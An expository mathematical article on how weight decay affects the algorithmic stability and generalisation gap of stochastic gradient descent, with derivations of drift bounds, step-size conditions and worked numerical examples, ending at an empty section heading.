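# Weight decay and the algorithmic stability of stochastic gradient descent

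## Two training runs that differ in one example

Weight decay shrinks all of a machine-learning model's weights by a small fraction at every training step. Practitioners use it to keep the model from fitting its training data too closely. In learning theory, algorithmic stability concerns how much replacing a single training example changes the result of training. If the change is small for every example, the trained model cannot, on average, do much better on its training data than on new data. Weight decay can reduce this change, and stability theory quantifies by how much.

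### The update and its penalty form

A model here is a vector of weights w. A loss function f(w; z) measures how badly the model with weights w does on an example z, say a photograph together with its correct label. The training set S = (z₁, …, zₙ) holds n examples, all independent draws from the same source. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks one of them at random at each step, computes the gradient ∇f(w; z), which points in the direction where the loss on that example climbs fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. (Real training usually averages the gradient over a small batch of examples. The theory is easiest with one.) With weight decay the update reads

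w ← (1 − αλ)w − α∇f(w; z).

The step size α, also called the learning rate, multiplies the gradient, and the decay coefficient λ sets how strongly the weights shrink. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, decay multiplies the weights by 0.99995 at each step. Over 20,000 steps, decay alone would multiply them by about 0.37.

For plain SGD there is a second way to read this update. The penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², half of λ times the squared length of the weight vector, has gradient λw. So a gradient step on the penalised loss f(w; z) + (λ/2)‖w‖² gives

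w − α(∇f(w; z) + λw) = (1 − αλ)w − α∇f(w; z),

which is the same update. Statisticians call the penalty ℓ2 regularisation or Tikhonov regularisation, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, treats "weight decay" as one more name for it. The equality belongs to plain SGD; it fails for SGD with momentum and for the popular optimiser Adam, as *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out.

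*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) uses a different convention for the decay coefficient. It follows a 1988 formulation by Hanson and Pratt in which the coefficient is the whole fraction removed per step, with no α in front. That coefficient equals α times the λ used here, so in the example above it is 0.00005, while λ is 0.0005. Using a value from one convention in the other without converting it gives a decay that is off by a factor of 1/α.

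### The gap and the twin runs

Write A(S) for the weights that a training procedure A returns on the dataset S. Two averages matter. The empirical risk R_S[w] is the average loss of w over the n training examples, and the population risk R[w] is its average loss over new examples from the same source. The generalisation gap is the expected difference between them,

gap = E( R[A(S)] − R_S[A(S)] ),

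where the expectation covers both the draw of S and the random choices inside A. For weights fixed in advance the difference averages out to zero. It stops doing so, as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes, once the procedure has used the sample to choose the weights. Both risks use f without the penalty. Including the penalty would change nothing, since (λ/2)‖w‖² does not depend on the example and cancels in the subtraction.

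Two datasets S and S′ are neighbouring if they have the same size n and differ in exactly one example. Twin runs train on S and S′ from the same initial weights and with the same random choices, so whenever one run picks the 17th example in S, the other picks the 17th example in S′. The drift δ_t is the Euclidean distance ‖w_t − w′_t‖ between their weights after t steps. It stays at zero until the runs first pick the example that differs.

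The definition of stability compares losses instead of weights. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, call a randomised procedure ε-uniformly stable if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every test example z,

E( f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z) ) ≤ ε.

The expectation is only over the random choices inside A, while the datasets and the test example are worst-case. Since S and S′ can be swapped, the inequality also bounds the absolute value of the left-hand side.

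The two runs share their random choices to keep the drift between them small enough to be useful. With unrelated random choices, they could end far apart even on identical data. Sharing the choices doesn't change the left-hand side, because the expectation of a difference equals the difference of the two expectations, however the runs' random choices are related.

### Why stability bounds the gap

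The proof fits in a few lines. Draw the training set S and, separately, n fresh examples z′₁, …, z′ₙ from the same source. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with zᵢ swapped for z′ᵢ. The procedure did not use z′ᵢ when it trained on S, so the loss there is an honest sample of the population risk:

E R[A(S)] = E (1/n) Σᵢ f(A(S); z′ᵢ).

For the empirical risk, notice that z′ᵢ has the same place in S⁽ⁱ⁾ that zᵢ has in S. All the examples come from one source, so exchanging the two names leaves the expectation alone:

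E R_S[A(S)] = E (1/n) Σᵢ f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′ᵢ).

Subtract the second line from the first:

gap = E (1/n) Σᵢ [ f(A(S); z′ᵢ) − f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′ᵢ) ].

Each term in the sum is the difference in loss at one test example after training on two neighbouring datasets, so its expectation lies between −ε and ε. Therefore |gap| ≤ ε. This is Theorem 2.2 of Hardt and colleagues, who subtract the two risks in the opposite order, which doesn't change the absolute value.

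The last displayed line is an equality, so the expected gap is exactly the average effect of swapping one example. The bound becomes loose only when the proof replaces that average with the worst case over all datasets and test examples, which can be much larger. Zhao warns that the worst-case condition may be too strong for large non-convex models, a class that includes most neural networks. A small ε therefore guarantees a small gap, but the gap may be small or large when ε is large.

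The theorem also bounds only an expectation, and somebody with one dataset may want a bound that holds with high probability. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) gives such a bound for deterministic procedures with a bounded loss, but it contains a term that grows like ε√n. That term shrinks if ε falls like 1/n, but not if ε falls only like 1/√n. A later result by Feldman and Vondrák, which Zhao reproduces, largely fixes this problem. It shows that, with probability at least 1 − p, the difference between the two risks is at most of the order of ε·log n·log(n/p) + √(log(1/p)/n).

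### From drift to loss

What remains is to find ε, and the usual route goes through the weights. Suppose that the gradient of the loss on any single example is never longer than L, with weight decay left out of the count. Then the loss cannot change faster than L per unit of distance, and for twin runs of T steps

E | f(w_T; z) − f(w′_T; z) | ≤ L · E δ_T.

If some number bounds the expected drift for every pair of neighbouring datasets, L times that number is a valid ε. To prove stability, it is therefore enough to find such a bound.

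A large drift does not show that a procedure is unstable, because two networks can be far apart in weight space and still make nearly the same predictions. For example, reordering a network's hidden units changes its weight vector without changing its output.

How the drift behaves depends mainly on four properties of the loss's shape. In the table, u and v are any two weight vectors and ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. Two of the examples use the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y⟨w,x⟩)) for a label y = ±1 and an input x of length at most 1. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009) show in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* that, as a function of y⟨w,x⟩, this loss has a slope of at most 1 in absolute value and a second derivative of at most 1/4.

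| Property | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient bound L | ‖∇f(u; z)‖ ≤ L for every example z | The logistic loss has L = 1. |
| Smoothness constant β | ‖∇f(u; z) − ∇f(v; z)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖ | The logistic loss has β = 1/4. |
| Convexity | f(u) ≥ f(v) + ⟨∇f(v), u − v⟩ | The hinge loss max(0, 1 − y⟨w,x⟩) is convex, but its kink rules out any finite β. |
| γ-strong convexity | f(u) ≥ f(v) + ⟨∇f(v), u − v⟩ + (γ/2)‖u − v‖² | The penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² is strongly convex with γ = λ. |

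(At a kink, any slope between those on the two sides can serve as the gradient.) A loss can have some of these properties without the others. Squared error in linear regression is smooth and convex, but its gradient is unbounded unless the weights are bounded. The logistic loss is convex but flattens out far from the origin, so it is not strongly convex. Adding the penalty makes it strongly convex, because the sum of a convex function and a λ-strongly convex one is λ-strongly convex.

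Strong convexity has a second form that is handier in proofs. Write down the inequality in the table, write it again with u and v exchanged, and add the two. The function values cancel, which leaves

⟨∇f(u) − ∇f(v), u − v⟩ ≥ γ‖u − v‖².

### From the minimiser to the training run

In the 1970s, Rogers, Devroye and Wagner used stability to analyse nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new point by a vote among the closest training points. A distant training point has no influence on the vote, and that was enough to prove a guarantee. Theories that count how many different functions a method could produce could not give a useful one, because the count is infinite.

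Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced uniform stability in 2002 and applied it to methods that minimise a penalised average loss. Let

F_S(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(w; zᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

with f convex in w, and let u be the minimiser of F_S and v the minimiser of F_S′, where S′ has z′ᵢ in place of zᵢ. How far apart can u and v be?

At a minimiser the gradient vanishes, so ∇F_S(u) = 0 and ∇F_S′(v) = 0. The two objectives differ in a single term of the sum, which gives

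∇F_S(v) = ∇F_S(v) − ∇F_S′(v) = (1/n) ( ∇f(v; zᵢ) − ∇f(v; z′ᵢ) ).

This vector has length at most 2L/n. Since F_S is λ-strongly convex,

λ‖u − v‖² ≤ ⟨∇F_S(u) − ∇F_S(v), u − v⟩ = −⟨∇F_S(v), u − v⟩ ≤ (2L/n)‖u − v‖.

Dividing by λ‖u − v‖ gives ‖u − v‖ ≤ 2L/(λn), and multiplying by L gives ε ≤ 2L²/(λn). Chaudhuri and colleagues prove the distance bound this way for L = 1. They used it to determine how much random noise to add to a trained classifier to keep any one person's record private.

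The bound cannot be improved in general. For a single weight w and the linear loss f(w; z) = −Lzw with z = ±1, the minimiser of F_S is L/λ times the average of the zᵢ, and flipping one zᵢ from +1 to −1 moves it by exactly 2L/(λn).

If n = 10,000, L = 1 and λ = 0.01, replacing one example moves the minimiser by at most 0.02, and the gap is also at most 0.02. With λ = 0.0001, both bounds rise to 2. The logistic loss of a model with all weights at zero is only about 0.69, so even in this favourable setting, too little decay makes the bound on the gap nearly useless.

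Published versions of the result differ by constant factors. Bousquet and Elisseeff remove an example instead of replacing it, and they write the penalty as λ‖w‖² without the half. Their distance bound, in the present notation, is L/(2λn). Halving λ to match the penalties doubles the bound, and going from removal to replacement doubles it again, to 2L/(λn). Zhao, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* and UBC's lecture slides *Regularization + Stability* (2022) all get 4L/(λn). They compare values of the objective instead of gradients, and they apply strong convexity at only one of the two minimisers. Applying it at both and adding the inequalities gives 2L/(λn). This argument needs no derivatives of the loss, so it also covers the hinge loss.

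A more serious difference is whether L bounds the gradient of the loss alone or of the penalised loss. The penalty adds the term λw to the gradient, which is unbounded unless the weights stay inside some ball. In the textbook's treatment of the hinge loss, with inputs of length at most D, including this term raises L from D to D + √(2λ).

The argument so far applies to the exact minimiser, which SGD does not return. Suppose each run stops within a distance r of its own minimiser. The triangle inequality then bounds the drift by 2r + 2L/(λn). With the numbers above, the second term matters only if r is about 0.01 or less. The problem is worse for a neural network, because its loss is not convex and may not have a single minimiser.

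Hardt and colleagues analysed the training procedure itself instead of the minimiser. Earlier guarantees for SGD held only if training used each example once, while theirs allow many passes over the data. Researchers are still extending this approach to other optimisers. For SGD with momentum, *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) reports only a handful of earlier studies.

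The proof compares the twin runs one step at a time. If SGD picks examples uniformly at random, each step uses the differing example with probability 1/n, and the two gradients can then push the runs apart by at most 2αL. At all other steps, both runs apply the same update rule to slightly different weights, which may widen or narrow the distance between them. Weight decay pulls both weight vectors toward the origin, and so toward each other.

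## How weight decay enters the distance recursion

Write G_z for the weight-decay update on an example z:

G_z(w) = (1 − αλ)w − α∇f(w; z).

We can bound the drift if we know how far apart a single update can push the runs and by how much it can multiply their existing distance.

### One step of the twin runs

At most steps both runs draw the same example z, and the new distance is ‖G_z(w_t) − G_z(w′_t)‖. The expansion factor q is the most by which an update on the same example can multiply a distance, so

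δ_{t+1} ≤ q δ_t.

With probability 1/n they pick the position where the datasets differ. One run then computes its gradient on z and the other on z′. Subtracting the two updates gives

w_{t+1} − w′_{t+1} = (1 − αλ)(w_t − w′_t) − α(∇f(w_t; z) − ∇f(w′_t; z′)).

Neither gradient is longer than L, so their difference is at most 2L long. As long as αλ ≤ 1,

δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − αλ)δ_t + 2αL.

Weight decay appears only in the first term of the recursion. Both runs shrink their weights by the same fraction whichever example they draw, so weight decay brings them closer together and does not increase the 2αL term. With α = 0.1 and L = 1, a step where the runs draw different examples adds at most 0.2 to the distance between them.

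Hardt and colleagues handle this case differently, through the length of a whole update, ‖w − G(w)‖. With decay, that length includes the penalty's gradient, so their theorem for strongly convex losses uses the larger L and projects the weights back into a bounded set after every step to keep it finite. Subtracting the two updates directly makes both the bounded set and the larger L unnecessary. (Projecting anyway does no harm, because projecting two points onto the same convex set never moves them further apart.)

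The draw at step t does not depend on the weights that the runs have reached, so the two cases average to

E δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 1/n) q E δ_t + (1/n)[(1 − αλ) E δ_t + 2αL].

For every value of q derived below, 1 − αλ is at most q. Putting q in its place gives the simpler form

E δ_{t+1} ≤ q E δ_t + 2αL/n,

which starts from δ₀ = 0. If the step size changes during training, each step has its own α and its own q. With α = 0.1, L = 1 and n = 10,000, the average push is 0.00002 per step.

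Most training code shuffles the dataset and goes through it in order instead of drawing each example independently, but the bound is the same. The draws now depend on one another, so the averaging above no longer works as written. However, the final drift is still at most a sum of pushes, each multiplied by the factors q of all later steps. Averaging a sum requires only the probability of each push, which is still 1/n at every step.

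A minibatch may contain the differing example more than once, so Lei, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Stability and Generalization for Minibatch SGD and Local SGD*, count how often it appears. In a batch of b independent draws, the number of appearances k has mean b/n. Each appearance supplies 1/b of the averaged gradient, so the push is at most 2αLk/b, and its mean is at most 2αL/n for any batch size. Their analysis does not include weight decay, but adding it does not change the push, for the same reason as before. The factor q also still applies, since an average of smooth losses is just as smooth and an average of convex losses is convex.

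With a larger batch, a larger share of steps push the runs apart, but each push is usually smaller. With n = 10,000 and b = 100, about one batch in a hundred contains the differing example, and it usually pushes the runs apart by at most 2αL/100. With single examples, one step in 10,000 gives a push of up to 2αL. A pass over the data takes n/b steps, so at a fixed step size the average push per pass falls from 2αL to 2αL/b. Raising α in proportion to b, a common practice, cancels this reduction.

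### How far one update can stretch a distance

Suppose first that the loss is smooth but perhaps not convex. For any two weight vectors u and v, the triangle inequality gives

‖G_z(u) − G_z(v)‖ ≤ (1 − αλ)‖u − v‖ + α‖∇f(u; z) − ∇f(v; z)‖ ≤ (1 − αλ + αβ)‖u − v‖,

so q = 1 + α(β − λ). This is Lemma 4.2 of Hardt and colleagues. Decay offsets the smoothness constant one for one, and the update contracts once λ exceeds β.

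The lemma has no condition on the step size, but its proof needs αλ ≤ 1. Without that condition, the first factor should be |1 − αλ|. For example, if the loss is constant (so β = 0) and αλ = 3, each update turns w into −2w and doubles every distance, but the formula gives q = −2. Ordinary training, with αλ around 0.00005, stays far below this limit.

The triangle inequality allows for the worst case, in which the gradient pushes the two weight vectors directly apart. A convex loss never does this, and its second derivatives show why. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of f(·; z), averaged along the straight line from v to u. Then ∇f(u; z) − ∇f(v; z) = H(u − v), and therefore

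G_z(u) − G_z(v) = (I − α(H + λI))(u − v),

where I is the identity matrix. Since H is symmetric, there is a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along each of which H simply multiplies by a number h. This eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. The update multiplies the part of u − v that lies along it by

1 − α(h + λ).

A weight decay of λ has the same effect on distances as an extra curvature of λ in every direction. Jung (2017), in *A Fixed-Point of View on Gradient Methods for Big Data*, shows the same increase in curvature for linear regression with a squared penalty.

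(Jung and *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (2018) both evaluate H at a single point between u and v. For a gradient with several components no such point need exist. The average along the line always works, and its eigenvalues obey the same limits.)

Smoothness keeps h between −β and β, and convexity raises the lower limit to 0. The factor q is the largest absolute value of 1 − α(h + λ) over the allowed range. This expression is linear in h, so only the two ends matter. For a convex smooth loss they give

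q = max{ |1 − αλ|, |1 − α(β + λ)| }.

Jung's paper and *On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation* (2020) both contain this formula, written for a general strongly convex loss. For α up to 2/(β + 2λ), the flat end, h = 0, gives the larger value, so q = 1 − αλ. For larger steps, the steep end, h = β, gives the larger value. The update overshoots there, so the difference between the runs changes sign and q = α(β + λ) − 1. This stays below 1 until α reaches 2/(β + λ), beyond which the update can expand distances.

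The same calculation recovers Lemma 4.2. For a smooth loss without convexity, the endpoint h = −β gives 1 + α(β − λ). The other endpoint, h = β, gives a value no larger than this in absolute value if and only if αλ ≤ 1.

| Loss | Decay | Expansion factor q | Step-size condition | Value for the logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | λ > 0 | 1 + α(β − λ) | α ≤ 1/λ | 1.24 |
| Convex and smooth | λ > 0 | 1 − αλ | α ≤ 2/(β + 2λ) | 0.99 |
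| Convex and smooth | none | 1 | α ≤ 2/β | 1 |

The last column uses β = 1/4 and α = 1, with λ = 0.01 in the first two rows. Those two rows describe the same update on the same loss, but the factor in the first is derived without using convexity. Over ten steps, a distance could grow more than eightfold at a factor of 1.24, but would shrink by about a tenth at 0.99. Losses with kinks need a different argument.

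The convex result also has a proof without second derivatives. Write d = u − v and g = ∇f(u; z) − ∇f(v; z). A convex β-smooth loss satisfies ⟨g, d⟩ ≥ ‖g‖²/β, an inequality that goes by the name of co-coercivity. Hardt and colleagues use it for the case without decay. With decay, expanding the square gives

‖(1 − αλ)d − αg‖² ≤ (1 − αλ)²‖d‖² − α( 2(1 − αλ)/β − α )‖g‖².

The bracketed factor multiplying ‖g‖² is non-negative exactly when α ≤ 2/(β + 2λ). Dropping that term and taking square roots gives q = 1 − αλ under the same condition as before.

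Published contraction factors for this case vary. The lemma in *Projected Push-Pull For Distributed Constrained Optimization Over Time-Varying Directed Graphs (extended version)* (Akgün, Dayı and colleagues, 2023) gives the full 1 − αλ for strong convexity λ and smoothness β + λ. Lei and colleagues give 1 − αλ/2 for α ≤ 1/(β + λ). The general lemma of Hardt and colleagues gives 1 − αλ(β + λ)/(β + 2λ), which lies between these two. Their stability theorem uses the full factor, which is correct by the eigenvalue argument but does not follow from their lemma. The choice matters because halving the rate of contraction can double the final bound on the drift. Convexity and smoothness alone cannot guarantee a factor smaller than 1 − αλ, because a convex loss may be flat in some direction, where the factor is exactly 1 − αλ.

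Without convexity, decay weaker than β can still bring the runs together when they are far apart. The inequality δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − αλ)δ_t + 2αL holds at every step, whichever example the runs draw, because two gradients never differ by more than 2L. *Implicit Regularisation in Diffusion Models* (Farghly, Rebeschini and colleagues, 2025) uses an inequality of this kind to study the training of diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. In the notation used here, once the distance reaches 4L/λ, decay removes at least twice as much as the gradients can add, so the distance shrinks to at most 1 − αλ/2 times its previous value. At shorter distances, the paper uses the smoothness bound, which allows the distance to grow if β exceeds λ.

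### Decay tightens the step-size condition

After Lemma 4.2, Hardt and colleagues remark that each of their theorems that depends on β has a counterpart with weight decay, in which β − λ replaces β. Matni and Mao (2019) repeat the remark in their lecture notes, *Algorithmic Stability and Stochastic Gradient Descent*. The replacement is correct for the growth terms, where 1 + αβ becomes 1 + α(β − λ), but it changes the step-size conditions, which also contain β, in the wrong direction.

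Their theorem for convex losses requires α ≤ 2/β. Replacing β with β − λ would loosen this to α ≤ 2/(β − λ), but the update is guaranteed not to expand distances only if α ≤ 2/(β + λ). For f = w²/2, which has β = 1, and λ = 0.5, the correct limit is α ≤ 4/3. The loosened condition permits α = 4, and at that step size every update multiplies distances by |1 − 4 × 1.5| = 5.

Both effects come from the expression 1 − α(h + λ). Adding λ reduces growth, which comes from the directions with the most negative curvature, but worsens overshooting, which comes from the directions with the most positive curvature. Anyone adapting a bound from the literature therefore has to check whether each β in it bounds negative or positive curvature. They also have to check any β in a denominator, because β − λ may be zero or negative.

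Ordinary values of weight decay barely lower the curvature limit. With α = 0.02, gradient descent without decay is stable for curvature up to 2/α = 100, and λ = 0.02 lowers the limit to 99.98. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) compared this limit with the measured sharpness of neural networks, which is the largest eigenvalue of the second-derivative matrix of the training loss. In full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness typically rises until it hovers around 2/α. For a small fully connected network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with these values of α and λ, it settled at about 80, far below 99.98.

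Even at the lower figure, the sharpness kept oscillating and the training loss still rose at some steps, as happens at the limit itself, so decay had not moved the training safely inside the limit. Saether and colleagues trace the drop to the pull of decay on the whole weight vector, which counteracts the sharpness's tendency to grow. In convolutional networks, the sharpness stayed near the expected level and oscillated less. Their experiments concern the behaviour of a single run, not the distance between twins, but they give a reason not to insert a measured sharpness into the table for a neural network. The table's conditions apply to the loss on every example, at all the weights between the two runs, and a measurement of the average loss at one point cannot establish them.

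### A one-dimensional example

For a single weight w and the loss f(w; z) = (h/2)(w − z)², the recursion becomes an equality. The gradient is h(w − z), so the update is

w ← (1 − α(h + λ))w + αhz.

Let d_t = w_t − w′_t be the difference between the runs, with its sign. Every step multiplies it by 1 − α(h + λ), and a step on the differing example also adds αh(z − z′). On average,

E d_{t+1} = (1 − α(h + λ)) E d_t + αh(z − z′)/n.

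If the multiplier lies strictly between −1 and 1, the mean settles where the push balances the contraction, at

h(z − z′)/((h + λ)n).

The step size has cancelled, so it affects how quickly the mean settles but not the value it settles at. That value is exactly the distance between the minimisers of the two penalised training objectives, so on average the twin runs end up that far apart.

With n = 100, h = 1 and z − z′ = 2, the mean difference between the runs is 0.02 without decay and 0.01 with λ = 1. At α = 0.1, each draw of the differing example pushes the runs apart by 0.2 in both cases. Ten further steps on shared examples reduce that 0.2 to about 0.07 without decay and about 0.02 with λ = 1. The difference never changes sign at this step size, so its mean is also the mean distance between the runs.

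The general factor for convex losses, 1 − αλ, omits the curvature h because a convex loss might have none. In this example, using it in place of the true multiplier gives a steady difference of h(z − z′)/(λn). At λ = 1 this is 0.02, twice the true value. At λ = 0.01 it is 2, about a hundred times the true value of 0.0198. When the loss itself has curvature in every direction, weak decay contributes little to the contraction, so a bound that includes only the contraction from decay can be very loose.

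Now let h = −1, so that the loss curves downward and the gradient step drives the weight away from z. The smoothness constant is still 1, and the multiplier is 1 + α(1 − λ). This matches the factor in Lemma 4.2, so smoothness alone cannot give a better factor. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, each step multiplies the difference by 1.05, and a hundred steps enlarge it about 130 times. At λ = 1, decay cancels the curvature, and each push stays at full size. At λ = 2, the multiplier is 0.9, the runs contract, and the mean difference settles at a size of 0.02. No usable loss curves downward everywhere, but neural network losses do so in some directions and regions, where decay has to outweigh the negative curvature to pull the runs together.

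## Convex losses: a bound that stops growing with training time

Suppose that the loss on every example is convex and β-smooth, that its gradient is never longer than L, and that the step size satisfies α ≤ 2/(β + 2λ). The expansion factor is then 1 − αλ, and the recursion for the average drift becomes

E δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − αλ) E δ_t + 2αL/n, with δ₀ = 0.

Each step adds at most 2αL/n on average, and every later step multiplies that contribution by 1 − αλ. After T steps the latest push still counts in full, and the first one has shrunk T − 1 times. The pushes form a geometric series:

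E δ_T ≤ (2αL/n) [1 + (1 − αλ) + … + (1 − αλ)^(T−1)] = (2L/(λn)) (1 − (1 − αλ)^T).

Multiplying by L turns this into a bound on uniform stability, and so on the generalisation gap:

ε ≤ (2L²/(λn)) (1 − (1 − αλ)^T).

As λ goes to 0, all T terms of the series go to 1 and the bound becomes 2αTL²/n, which grows in proportion to training time. This is the bound in Theorem 3.8 of Hardt and colleagues for a constant step size. With any positive λ, the bound levels off at 2L²/(λn), which is also the bound for the exact minimiser of the penalised training loss.

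### How long a difference lasts

Decay shrinks an old difference to about 37% of its size after 1/(αλ) steps and to about 5% after three times as many, so 1/(αλ) measures how long differences persist. The bound on the drift is the average push, 2αL/n, times 1/(αλ), which equals 2L/(λn). The step size α cancels because larger steps cause larger pushes but also make old differences fade sooner.

Suppose n = 50,000, L = 1, α = 0.1 and the batch size is 128. One pass over the data (an epoch) then takes 391 steps, and 200 epochs take 78,200. The average push does not depend on the batch size, so the formula applies unchanged.

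| Decay coefficient λ | Memory in epochs | Bound on ε after 10 epochs | After 200 epochs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 0.016 | 0.31 | none |
| 0.00005 | 512 | 0.015 | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| 0.0005 | 51 | 0.014 | 0.078 | 0.08 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

With λ = 0.0005 the memory is 20,000 steps, and 200 epochs are enough to bring the bound within 2% of its ceiling. After 10 epochs the same decay has made almost no difference. Weight decay improves this bound only when training lasts for a large fraction of the memory or longer. Training without decay would reach the same bound of 0.078 after about 50 epochs, so this amount of decay lowers the bound about as much as stopping a quarter of the way through the run.

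The logistic loss meets the assumptions, with L = 1 and a step-size limit of almost 8. A logistic model with all weights at zero has a loss of 0.69, so a bound of 0.078 on the gap is informative, but a bound of 0.31 is much less so. People train image networks with similar settings, but these numbers do not apply there because a network's loss is not convex. A larger λ always tightens the bound but makes the training data harder to fit.

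Averaging the weights over all steps of the run, instead of keeping the last ones, lowers the bound further. Hardt and colleagues show that averaging halves the bound when there is no weight decay, which here brings it to 0.16. With λ = 0.0005, averaging the drift bound over the run gives 0.060 instead of 0.078. The gain shrinks as training gets longer, because the drift bound is then at its ceiling for most of the run.

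### Step sizes that change during training

Let the step size at step t be α_t. The push from step t then has weight α_t times the product of (1 − α_sλ) over all later steps s. Multiplied by λ, this weight is the difference between two consecutive products, so the sum telescopes:

E δ_T ≤ (2L/(λn)) (1 − (1 − α₁λ)(1 − α₂λ)⋯(1 − α_Tλ)).

The ceiling is the same for every schedule whose steps all satisfy α_t ≤ 2/(β + 2λ).

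Theorists often use α_t = 1/(λt) for strongly convex objectives. Under this schedule, the memory at step t is 1/(α_tλ) = t steps, which is the whole run so far. A push at step t is at most 2L/(λt), and later steps multiply it by t/T, so at most 2L/(λT) remains at the end, whether the push came early or late.

With λ = 0.0005, the first step size is 2,000, and for the logistic loss the steps are too large to satisfy the condition until about step 251. Theorem 3.10 of Hardt and colleagues handles this by showing that the runs have at most a β/(γn) chance of using the differing example during the first β/γ steps, where β and γ are the smoothness and strong convexity of the penalised loss. If they do use it, the proof takes the largest possible loss, M, as the bound, so the final bound is (2L² + βM)/(γn). In the logistic example with n = 50,000 and M = 1, the extra term, βM/(γn), is only 0.01.

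*Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2016) avoids the extra term by capping the step size at 1/β. The cap is easy to apply in practice, and a step size of 2,000 would be impractical anyway.

### Why Theorem 3.9 has a larger L

Hardt and colleagues' Theorem 3.9 covers constant step sizes and gives ε ≤ 2L²/(γn) for a γ-strongly convex loss. With γ = λ, the formula matches the ceiling above, but their L also has to bound the penalty's gradient λw, so they have to keep the weights in a bounded set.

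The analysis uses a ball that is sure to contain the minimiser w*. If the loss at w = 0 is 1, the penalised training loss at w* is at most 1. This loss includes the penalty (λ/2)‖w*‖², so ‖w*‖ ≤ √(2/λ). Inside a ball of that radius, the penalty's gradient λw has norm at most √(2λ), so the Lipschitz constant rises from L to L + √(2λ).

When decay is weak, the larger constant raises the ceiling only slightly. With λ = 0.0005 and L = 1, the constant is 1.03 and the ceiling goes from 0.080 to 0.085. At λ = 0.5, the constant doubles and the ceiling is four times as high. The bound can be much looser without a separate bound on the gradient. Hardt and colleagues note that L is at most β times the diameter of the ball. For the logistic loss at λ = 0.0005, that product is about 32, which gives a bound on ε of about 80, roughly a thousand times the bound with L = 1.

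Directly subtracting the two updates avoids the larger L and allows step sizes up to 2/(β + 2λ), about twice the limit in Theorem 3.9.

### Random draws and a fixed order

The bound is an average over the random order of the examples. Suppose instead that training cycles through the data in one fixed order, one example at a time. The runs then meet the differing example exactly once per pass, and the final drift depends on where in the order it sits. The worst place is the very end, because the last push has then had no time to shrink. The push from one pass earlier has shrunk by (1 − αλ)^n, the one before that by the square of this factor, and so on. Wu and colleagues sum the series to get

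δ_T ≤ 2αL / (1 − (1 − αλ)^n).

Averaging the corresponding limit over all n positions gives 2L/(λn), the same ceiling as for random draws. The gap between the worst position and this average depends on the length of the memory relative to a pass. With n = 50,000, α = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and single examples, the memory is 0.4 passes, and the drift bound rises to 0.22 just after each push and falls to 0.02 before the next. With equal batches of 128, the memory is 51 passes and each push is 128 times smaller, so the worst case is 0.081 and the average is 0.080.

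Without decay, the bound after k passes is 2αLk wherever the differing example appears. If examples are drawn independently, an unlucky run could pick the differing example at every step. The worst-case bound with decay is then 2L/λ, which does not improve with more data.

Differentially private training hides whether any one person's record was in the dataset. Wu and colleagues do this by adding random noise to the finished weights. They scale the noise to the worst-case drift because noise scaled to the average drift could expose someone whose record happened to come last.

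### Can the bound be improved?

This bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because the linear loss −Lzw with z = ±1 attains it, just as it attains the bound for the exact minimiser. The gradient of this loss does not depend on w, so a step on a shared example multiplies the difference between the runs by exactly 1 − αλ, and an example flipped from +1 to −1 adds exactly 2αL. For the test example z = −1, the difference in loss is L times the difference between the runs. Every inequality in the derivation is then an equality, so ε equals the bound for every T, with or without weight decay.

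Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Stability of SGD* (2022), ask whether the original theorems are tight. For convex losses they construct a case with ε ≥ (L/(2n)) Σα_t, where the sum is over all steps. With L = 1 this is a quarter of the upper bound in Theorem 3.8. Their loss is flat in one direction, and the differing example pushes the two runs opposite ways along it. All other examples are perpendicular to that direction, so updates on them don't reduce the gap between the runs.

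For γ-strongly convex losses, they find a case with ε ≥ 1/(16γn), which matches Theorem 3.9 in its dependence on γ and n. The proof in the paper's first version, *Stability of SGD* (2021), sets the smallest curvature to half the largest, so it does not cover weak decay on a strongly curved loss, where λ may be thousands of times smaller than β. The linear example covers this case because a linear loss satisfies the smoothness condition for every β.

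Real datasets rarely contain an example perpendicular to all the others. When inputs overlap, the other examples help reduce the distance between the runs, as the curvature h did in the one-dimensional example. Zhang and colleagues prove a stability bound for linear models whose loss, as a function of the prediction, has curvature between γ and β. Let ξ be the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ over inputs x of length at most 1. If n is large enough relative to the dimension, the average effect of swapping one example is at most 16L²/(ξγn), however long training lasts. Bounding an average over datasets is weaker than proving uniform stability, but it is enough to bound the expected gap.

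The theorem requires λ to be at least γ/n⁴, which the paper describes as negligible decay, but it also requires α ≤ λ/(2β²). With n = 50,000 and β = γ = 1, the smallest permitted λ is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹, which limits α to about 8 × 10⁻²⁰. At that step size, the ordinary bound without decay would take at least 10²⁰ steps to become worse than this one.

The result is more useful at ordinary decay values. With λ = 0.0005 and the same β and γ, it allows α up to 0.00025 and gives a tighter bound than 2L²/(λn) whenever ξ exceeds 0.004. So the data can provide much of the stability that weight decay otherwise would, though the proof still needs some decay to allow a reasonable step size.

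### Training loss in place of the gradient bound

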